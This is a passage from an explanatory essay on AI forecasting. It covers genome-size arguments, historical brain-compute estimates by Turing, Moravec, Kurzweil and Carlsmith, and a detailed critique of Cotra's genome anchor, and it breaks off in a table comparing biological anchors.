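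Human behaviour and language also depend on information outside the genome. A single library holds far more than 50 million bytes, and much of what forecasters want from an AI, such as writing software or doing science, depends on what earlier generations worked out and taught. The genome is enough to produce a scientist only in a world that already has schools and books. Anyone who uses the genome to set an upper limit on the length of an AI's code therefore has to assume that the AI will also learn from human culture.

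### What a short design leaves open

Even if a design of 25 million bytes exists, finding it could be extremely hard. That length is 200 million bits, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power of 200 million, which has about 60 million digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Even trying every 100-byte program would be impossible, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them. A search can succeed only if there is some way to tell which faulty programs are closer to working. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program for a given object. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that such a method would have to run all the candidates and could wait forever for one that never halts.

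Human existence is weak evidence that a design for intelligence is easy to find. Some people infer that engineers should be able to find one because evolution did, by keeping partial successes. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom point out a selection effect in this inference. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰, its inhabitants would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, because nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failure. Shulman and Bostrom then consider what other evidence might support the argument.

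Kurzweil's plan avoids a blind search because he wants to learn the design by scanning and modelling working brains. In Edge's essay, he expected to have the hardware by 2020 and the software by around 2030. Myers objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people already understood about the brain, so his exponential curve had no starting point. Novella added that some problems get harder as they near completion, so each small gain takes more work than the one before. He contrasted this with sequencing the genome, where he thought the last tenth was no harder than the first. In fact, geneticists didn't finish the last 8% until 2022, which strengthens his general point.

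A short program can also require far too much computation to run. A few hundred lines of code are enough to play perfect chess by working out the result of every possible sequence of moves. But chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second, without repeating any, would need about a billion times the age of the universe. Simulated evolution might be another example. Its code could be shorter than the human genome, but Cotra's middle estimate for the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons was 10⁴¹ FLOP. Carmack describes current AI as "a simple program exploited at massive scale", and his estimate of the code's length doesn't determine how large that scale must be.

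Whether people could understand the design is a separate question. Azerbayev (2022) calls the claim that they could the "legibility hypothesis" and discusses it through a dialogue between two imaginary researchers. One is 95% confident that people can work out the genome's algorithm for general intelligence, or something equivalent. He cites the Python interpreter, a program of about a megabyte with extremely varied behaviour, which a single programmer wrote. The other puts the probability at perhaps 1%. He replies that writing a complex program is different from deciphering one that evolved with no pressure to be readable. He would rather use large amounts of data and computing power to train machines to find the algorithm, so that nobody has to understand it.

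One of Myers's examples supports the second researcher. RHEB, a protein active in the brain, is a chain of only 184 amino acids. Myers mocks Kurzweil for supposedly reducing it to 12 bytes. He seems to get this figure by giving each amino acid one byte and applying the compression ratio for the whole genome. Protein sequences hardly compress, so 100 bytes is more realistic, but nobody could have worked out what the protein does from those 100 bytes. Biologists had to discover by experiment that it activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, and that this helps control how cells multiply. Compression makes a design even harder to read, because it removes repetition that helps reveal patterns.

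Kurzweil's argument succeeds against the claim he was answering. A trillion lines of code at 25 bytes each would fill 25 terabytes, about 32,000 times the capacity of the genome, and no plausible allowance for the egg cell would close that gap. His limit applies to the length of one design, which is sufficient if it has a world to learn from. Other designs could be much shorter, as Carmack expects, or much longer, for instance if programmers wrote in by hand what a child would learn.

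## Forecasts that match computers to the brain

An AI with a short design could still need an enormous machine to run it. The best-known forecasts of AI focus on the machine, estimating how much the brain stores or computes and predicting the year when a computer will match it.

### Turing's estimate of storage

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with roughly 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

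Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower values and thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of the total, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. For scale, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He saw little need for faster machines, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

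His reduction to 10⁹ bits was a guess, although Landauer's memory tests later gave the same figure for what an adult remembers. Computers had this much memory by the predicted date. Many new home computers in 2000 had 128 megabytes, or almost exactly 10⁹ bits. But no program of that time could play the game nearly as well as predicted.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests in 2025. Interrogators correctly identified the language model GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona. Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, also met Turing's standard. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, 6,500 times Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits, though a smaller model might also have met the standard.

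Turing expected programming to be the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce about 10⁹ digits. To save work, he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the structure of this "child machine" to hereditary material, and hoped it would contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but didn't estimate how much computation the learning would take.

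### Moravec's retina

Moravec based his forecasts mainly on speed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed. He counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10¹² per second, a million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers were using.

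He later switched to the retina, because programs for robot vision did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
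4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes 10¹⁴.

In 1988 Moravec had multiplied by 10,000 and got 10¹³, which *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. The 1998 paper's own neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would give a factor of only 1,000. Moravec scaled by volume instead because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. If computing power doubles every two years, raising the factor from 1,000 to 100,000 delays the forecast by 13 years.

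He checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the check does little to support the estimate.

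Step 2 is also doubtful. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures, and the networks may use far more operations than the task requires.

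The 2010 date that Yudkowsky criticises was for a $10 million supercomputer. *Mind Children* predicts that $1,000 personal computers will reach the same speed by 2030. In a 1998 paper, Moravec argues that nobody would use a supercomputer to do what any person can do, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. He predicts $1,000 computers with 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he allows more time for machines to use that power well and expects computers of the same speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

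Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, exceeds 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. But the card has only 16 gigabytes of memory, about 6,000 times less than the 100 terabytes he estimated for the brain at one byte per synapse.

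### Kurzweil's connections

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money (about $6,000 in 2019 money) to reach that speed by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 1,800 times slower than he predicted. Specialised chips came closer, and Carlsmith lists one that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200 times slower than the prediction.

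Kurzweil lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ in 2005, for simulating what each region of the brain does. He allowed 10¹⁹ for simulating the details of every neuron and connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, fits a formula to the history of computing, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

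This gives 10¹⁶ for 2023. The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and should have been about 11 months by 2023.

The formula implies that a dollar would buy 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reports an actual increase of about 11,200 times after inflation. Computing per dollar therefore doubled about every 16 months, but the total increase was about one-twentieth of what the formula implied. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2023 performed roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per second at 32-bit precision, or about 1/200 of 10¹⁶.

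Kurzweil forecast the software separately. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that many observers accept his view of hardware but that the software is more controversial. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected in his 2005 book that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. That is six years after his date for the hardware, and he kept the 2029 forecast in his 2024 book.

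| Forecast | Brain estimate | Machine that would match it | Date | Hardware around that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits, a small part of the brain's storage | One computer | About 2000 | 10⁹ bits in a home computer |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Over 10¹³ for $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Over 10¹⁴ from a $999 card in 2025 |
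| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $4,000 computer | 2019 | 10¹⁴ from a $10,000 chip in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 computer | 2023 | About 5 × 10¹³ from a $1,000 card |

### Counting operations at synapses

Kurzweil's 1999 calculation is an example of the most common way to estimate the brain's speed from its structure:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

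| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 2 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

AI Impacts' best guess is that neurons average between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second. Kurzweil's figure of 200 is close to a maximum, since his 2005 book allows five milliseconds for a neuron to reset. Carlsmith argues that such a high average would take more energy than the brain has. He cites Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. Recordings can overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the active neurons. Kurzweil's estimate falls to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's, if one spike per second replaces 200.

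One FLOP per spike is enough in a simple model, where the computer adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The effect of a real synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher whom Carlsmith cites allows 40 FLOP per spike to model this. Real synapses also sometimes fail to release their chemical signal, but a computer can imitate random failures with little computation. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike leaves room for such complications.

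Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range, partly because some of its processes are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little, since they are generally slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

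These estimates assume that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update could take several operations. This computation is specific to one way of writing the simulation, and better software or hardware could avoid much of it.

### Carlsmith's range and other estimates

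Carlsmith tried three other methods. One starts with a task that computers already do. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the classifier falls short of human vision. He then assumes that classifying pictures takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. He calls his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement between this estimate and the synapse method's is only weak support.

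Another method uses Landauer's principle (named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who measured memory), a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ eight-bit FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper limit on what an AI needs, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's.

The last method compares communication in the brain with communication in computers. AI Impacts counted spikes crossing synapses as messages, then used the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers to convert the brain's message rate into 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate.

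Carlsmith concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range for the computing power needed to match what the brain can do. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. Brain emulation, which copies the brain's internal workings, could require vastly more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would take between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on whether the simulation tracks groups of neurons or single molecules. Carlsmith's approach is more relevant to forecasting AI because a useful AI only has to match the brain's abilities.

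Later estimates mostly adjust these numbers. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses a central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for an AI, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient AI designs. Byrnes argued in 2023 that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Cotra's figure, would probably be enough. Nobody has yet shown by experiment which figure is closer to what an AI would need.

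Hardware has already passed both. Nvidia rates Rubin, its leading AI chip for 2026, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on four-bit numbers, 50 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵. He guessed that eight-bit precision would be adequate, and the chip could run much slower at eight bits and still exceed his estimate.

### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Counting connections gives a very different impression. Leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the most useful figures come from models that anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 10¹² parameters. The brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses. The largest models of late 2026 may well be bigger than Kimi K2.

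This ratio doesn't show how far AI has to go, because a parameter and a synapse do different amounts of computation. A synapse is active between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. A typical language model uses each parameter once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, but some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion, or 3% of its total. Each of those parameters takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At five tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read, the model needs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

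A network can also use one parameter in many places. Image classifiers often apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and performs 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture, or roughly 170 for each parameter. The brain can't share weights like this, so it needs separate synapses to detect the same kind of edge in two parts of the visual field.

Parameters and synapses also differ in precision. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, and sometimes in as few as four, while the measurements of rat synapses suggest a capacity of 4.1 to 4.7 bits per synapse. But a synapse's existence also conveys information, because it shows which of many possible neurons are connected. In an ordinary neural network, the design fixes which units a parameter connects, so the parameter only stores the strength of the connection.

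Chips are also much faster than neurons. A chip runs more than a billion cycles a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times, so a chip can reuse the same circuits for many connections. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold 5.8 × 10¹¹ four-bit weights, and at full speed the chip can perform about 87,000 operations per second for each one. The brain performs between one and ten per synapse, if its total is 10¹⁵ operations per second. A single chip exceeds the brain's estimated speed, but storing one four-bit weight for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take over 170 chips.

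To convert the brain's FLOP/s into parameters, a forecaster therefore has to assume how many operations each parameter performs per second. Cotra assumes 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time the model runs, and 0.1 to 10 runs per second. She bases the range of runs per second on firing rates, reading and speaking speeds, and human reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could have from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses.

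*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) treats one run of the model as equivalent to one second of brain activity and assumes 10 FLOP per parameter. Under these assumptions, Carlsmith's range corresponds to 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. If the model ran ten times a second instead, it would need only a tenth as many parameters for the same FLOP/s. Any match between the parameter count and the number of synapses therefore depends partly on how often the forecaster assumes the model runs.

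### Running a mind and making one

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would cover only the computation needed to run a finished mind, not the computation needed to train it. GPT-3 shows how much the two can differ. It has 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters, so producing a token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A computer that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full efficiency could produce nearly 3,000 tokens a second. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same computer about ten years.

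Moravec recognized this difference in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines inside them, then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now do much the same, training a model once and running many copies. But his dates predict when the robot's own computer will become affordable. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. He didn't estimate whether that would be enough to train a humanlike mind.

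Designing the system takes additional resources. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That was 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, yet nobody had software that could make it do everything a person can. If his estimate is about right, AI was by then limited by software, or by the computation and data needed to produce it.

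Forecasters can quantify part of that shortage. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't know how to write directly, so an estimate of training compute includes some of the difficulty of design. Researchers still have to choose the network's structure, the data and the tasks. Forecasters also need to know how many parameters the model has and how much experience it needs to set them, and the brain's FLOP/s does not determine either.

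## Turning genome size into a training-compute estimate

Cotra's 2020 report estimates the computation needed to train a model, which the hardware forecasts left out, as well as the computation needed to run it. It asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra interpreted this as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She thinks a model that could do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough.

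The report first estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, then projects when someone will be able to pay for it. The genome is used only in the first step, as one of six biological starting points, or anchors. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were still changing and that it might contain errors.

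### The formula

For four of the six anchors, Cotra calculates the training compute from this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train P parameters. Cotra estimated K and α partly from how much data earlier models needed.

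A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that a language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. A model that performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast has the same F as the brain.

Cotra uses her central figure of 10¹⁶ for F. She divided the brain's figure by ten because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about 100 because human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, are more compact than cameras, capture more detail and take less energy to make.

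H depends on how long it takes to find out whether the model did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft may get no result until the game ends ten minutes later, and one attempting a hard maths problem may work for an hour before checking its answer. An animal's genes are tested once per lifetime, by whether the animal reproduces.

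A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. Suppose an image classifier is told whether its answer was right only when a coin lands heads. It needs more pictures, but a computer can still process them all at once. A robot that makes coffee gets clear feedback, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, boiled the water and filled the cup, in that order. Cotra treats H separately because horizons were getting longer as tasks became harder, and a forecast that simply extended the data needs of past models would miss this. The Atari games researchers used in 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, while StarCraft and Dota, which they were using by 2020, had horizons of five to ten minutes.

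The formula covers only the compute for running the model itself. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that Cotra adds nothing for running the environment in which the model learns. That could matter if the model has to spend years in a detailed simulated world.

In one example Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs only 1.7 times as many data points. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the data a language model needs grows in direct proportion to its number of parameters, which would make α equal to one. Commenting on nostalgebraist's 2022 post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times as large as existing ones would therefore need ten times as much computation as Cotra's report implied. The correction matters much less for the genome anchor, because its model would have only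 half as many parameters as the 2019 language model GPT-2.

### The genome anchor

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps F at 10¹⁶ and sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸. She reasons that evolution searched through small genomes that could build large brains, not through all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

She places the genome anchor between two extremes. At one, researchers write down a baby's learning algorithm, and the model then learns as a child does. At the other, they have to repeat evolution's entire search for that algorithm. Under the genome anchor, they still have to search, but only for the values that fill a model the size of the genome, using methods about as efficient as those that train ordinary networks.

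The horizon is long because Cotra expects a transformative model to need an ability that evolution selected for, most likely the ability to learn new skills quickly. Existing training methods are very inefficient by human standards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a professional player needs a few years. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Cotra doubts that researchers will write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. She expects them to use an ordinary algorithm to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. A developer comparing how well two models learn a skill that takes months might have to let both learn for months.

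Cotra therefore sets H between one and 32 subjective years, with a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. With one data point per parameter, the calculation is:

10¹⁶ × (1.7 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP

This is about four billion times the computation used to train GPT-3. Training would span 750 million episodes of 5.5 years each, or about four billion years of experience.

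Cotra reports a median of about 3 × 10³³ for this anchor, and Epoch AI's summary gives about 10³³. The simple calculation doesn't have to match either figure, because Cotra combined probability distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying single values. The result also depends on the number of data points per parameter, and two or three would give her median. The values K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 would give 29 at this model size, for a total of 3.7 × 10³⁴. A range of 10³³ to 3 × 10³³ is therefore more precise than the method can justify.

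### Changing the genome size and the horizon

Cotra took the 750-megabyte figure from Wikipedia and thought it fairly certain, but she acknowledged that a more careful analysis would consider what fraction of the genome matters for the brain. To allow for this and other uncertainties, she let P vary by about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

The table shows how the result changes with P and H, with F at 10¹⁶ and one data point per parameter.

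| Parameters | Horizon | Training FLOP | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10⁸ (whole genome) | 5.5 years | 1.3 × 10³³ | |
| 7.5 × 10⁸ | 32 years | 7.5 × 10³³ | 6 times more |
| 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1 year | 2.4 × 10³² | 5 times less |
| 6.4 × 10⁷ (functional DNA) | 5.5 years | 1.1 × 10³² | 12 times less |
| 7.5 × 10⁶ (1% of the genome) | 5.5 years | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 100 times less |
| 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1 day | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 times less |
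| 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1 hour | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 48,000 times less |

If the number of data points per parameter is fixed, the training-compute estimate falls by the same factor as the genome size. Lossless compression shrinks the genome by only about a quarter, so it changes the estimate little. Counting only functional DNA lowers the estimate by a factor of 12, and using the disputed figure of 7.5 megabytes lowers it by a factor of 100. If α is 0.8, the same hundredfold cut in genome size would lower the estimate only 40-fold, because smaller models would need more data points per parameter.

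Counting one parameter per byte is also a convention. One parameter per base pair would give 3 × 10⁹ parameters, four times as many. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, as in many AI models, 3.75 × 10⁸ parameters could store as much information as the genome.

The horizon, H, has a much larger effect because its value is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Cotra considers anything from one second to several years plausible for ordinary neural networks, and calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. Shortening the horizon from 5.5 years to one day changes the estimate by a factor 20 times as large as counting only 1% of the genome instead of all of it.

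People can shorten the horizon by rewarding an AI for steps that usually lead to good results, just as adults praise a child for brushing their teeth instead of waiting decades to see how the teeth turn out. A model may also succeed without mastering the long-term part of a task. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of only about two minutes but beat people at a game that lasts about 20 minutes, because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that an AI as capable as a person probably wouldn't need horizons of years, since most human projects are shorter or consist of shorter parts.

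*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, from a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length (H) can't in practice predict the training compute for transformative AI. H is hard to measure accurately, and developers can save computation in ways the formula leaves out, such as by teaching easy tasks before hard ones. If this is right, the genome anchor multiplies P, which is fairly well defined, by a number that nobody can measure well enough to use.

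### Two ways to read the hypothesis

Cotra gives two interpretations of the genome anchor. In the first, researchers in 2020 could have designed a transformative model with only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters if they had spent two to five years trying. In the second, they would train an ordinary, much larger network, and the genome would indicate only how many of its data points need a long horizon.

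Cotra is very sceptical that researchers could quickly design such a small model. It would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, whereas an ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 each time it runs. She says it would have over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network, although her central figures (3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for an ordinary network) imply about 400,000 times fewer. Ordinary networks have so many parameters partly because their designers don't need to know how to solve the problem. Removing nearly all of them would make the work more like conventional programming, and researchers would need to know much more about how the brain works. She adds that a design with so few parameters would take far less computation to train, so researchers would probably have used one already if it were easy to find.

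One possible design has two stages, in which a small network generates a much larger one, like the g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues. Filan compared it with HyperNEAT, an older method of the same kind. He liked the idea but said it didn't seem to work well, and Cotra had a similar impression of related methods. The g-networks later did better, but their highest compression was still less than a hundredth of what the genome anchor requires.

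Even with a suitable design, researchers might be unable to find the right parameters. The standard training method adjusts parameters in small steps and works well on ordinary networks. There is little evidence about how it would work on a genome-like network, in which a single parameter could affect millions of connections. Such a network might need far more data than the formula predicts.

*Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* uses genome size much as Kurzweil did, as only an upper limit on the complexity of the human learning algorithm, and says that Cotra's version "makes no sense to me". This more cautious argument can't give a FLOP estimate, because a simple algorithm can still be very hard to find. Cotra gets an estimate only by assuming that the search would take about as much compute per parameter as ordinary training.

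Cotra finds the other interpretation more plausible. Suppose a simulated animal has to learn both how to control a complicated body and that walking left earns a reward after 10,000 steps. Learning to walk might take a million short data points, but "keep going left" is so simple that ten long data points might be enough. The average horizon would then be only about 1.1 steps. The small size of the genome may similarly be a hint that there is little to learn over the longest horizons.

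By her figures, this could mean very few long data points. An ordinary network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and one data point for each would need 3 × 10¹⁴ data points. If only 7.5 × 10⁸ of them, or one in 400,000, lasted 5.5 years and the rest lasted 32 seconds each, the average would be just under eight minutes, and training would take 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP. This is nearly the same as the total for the small model, because the rare long data points account for more than nine-tenths of the compute.

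The estimate therefore doesn't require anyone to build a genome-like network, but it does assume that the genome's byte count is a good guide to the number of long lessons. Cotra mentions other ways to estimate that number. One assumes that 1% or 10% of all the data must have a long horizon, which would require thousands of times more compute. In another, each longer timescale takes a fixed fraction of the data left over from the shorter ones. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She doesn't think there is a strong case for preferring the genome to these alternatives.

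### The mouse test

Cotra's other main objection is that the genome anchor implies that some impressive AI systems should have been cheap to train by 2020. Her example is a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. People take several hours to learn to play one well, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds.

She assumes that the model would have to be at least a tenth as powerful as a mouse's brain, since there is solid evidence that mice can learn complex behaviour. A mouse has about 10¹² synapses, which gives its brain about 10¹² FLOP/s, so F is 10¹¹. She estimates that an ordinary network of that power would have 3 × 10⁹ parameters and take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million. It wouldn't be surprising if nobody had spent that much on training a model to play games.

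If the genome set the number of parameters, the cost would be far lower. The mouse genome is about as long as the human one, so P is again 7.5 × 10⁸. With one data point per parameter, the training compute is:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This would cost $2.7 million, although the report gives $2.25 million. Many companies could have afforded that in 2020. Researchers had tried to build fast learners, but none of these systems could learn complex new skills, such as games, over several subjective minutes. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

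The comparison exaggerates the effect of genome size because Cotra used different rules for the two models. She assumed about 22 data points per parameter for the ordinary network, following her values for K and α, but only one for the genome-sized network. The table applies each rule to both models.

| Model | One data point per parameter | K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 3 × 10⁹ parameters | $11 million | $230 million |
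| Genome-sized network, 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters | $2.7 million | $77 million |

Under either rule, the genome-sized network is only three or four times cheaper. It would have cost $77 million to train, far more than AlphaStar, which Cotra estimated cost about $1 million. So the lack of fast game learners in 2020 was strong evidence against the genome anchor only if one data point per parameter was enough.

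In 2020 GPT-3 could already learn in context, picking up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Cotra discounted this at the time because a person would already know how to do the tasks and could finish them in under a minute. In 2023 DeepMind described Adaptive Agent, a network with a few hundred million parameters that had practised on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It adapted to new tasks in that world as quickly as people did. The model had no more parameters than the genome has bytes, and its performance was close to what the mouse test required, although its tasks were much shorter than learning a full video game.

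General-purpose models have improved too. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by early 2026 they could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to doing ones that take a day. They have since passed that mark. A model can complete a long task without learning a new skill, and a language model that seems to be learning a game may have already read guides to it. But we can no longer safely argue that the genome anchor must be wrong because AI can't learn quickly.

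But the way language models acquired these abilities is evidence against the genome anchor's long horizon. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, almost exactly the budget in the mouse test, and all of its training was on predicting the next token. Its ability to learn in context therefore came from data points with a horizon of less than a second. Developers have since added training on longer tasks, but a single attempt lasts minutes or hours, not years. If such training can produce a model that learns as well as a person, the genome anchor's values for H are far too high, whatever the right value for P.

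### The genome anchor among the six

Cotra gave each anchor a weight equal to her probability that it best represents the minimum training compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | How it works | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
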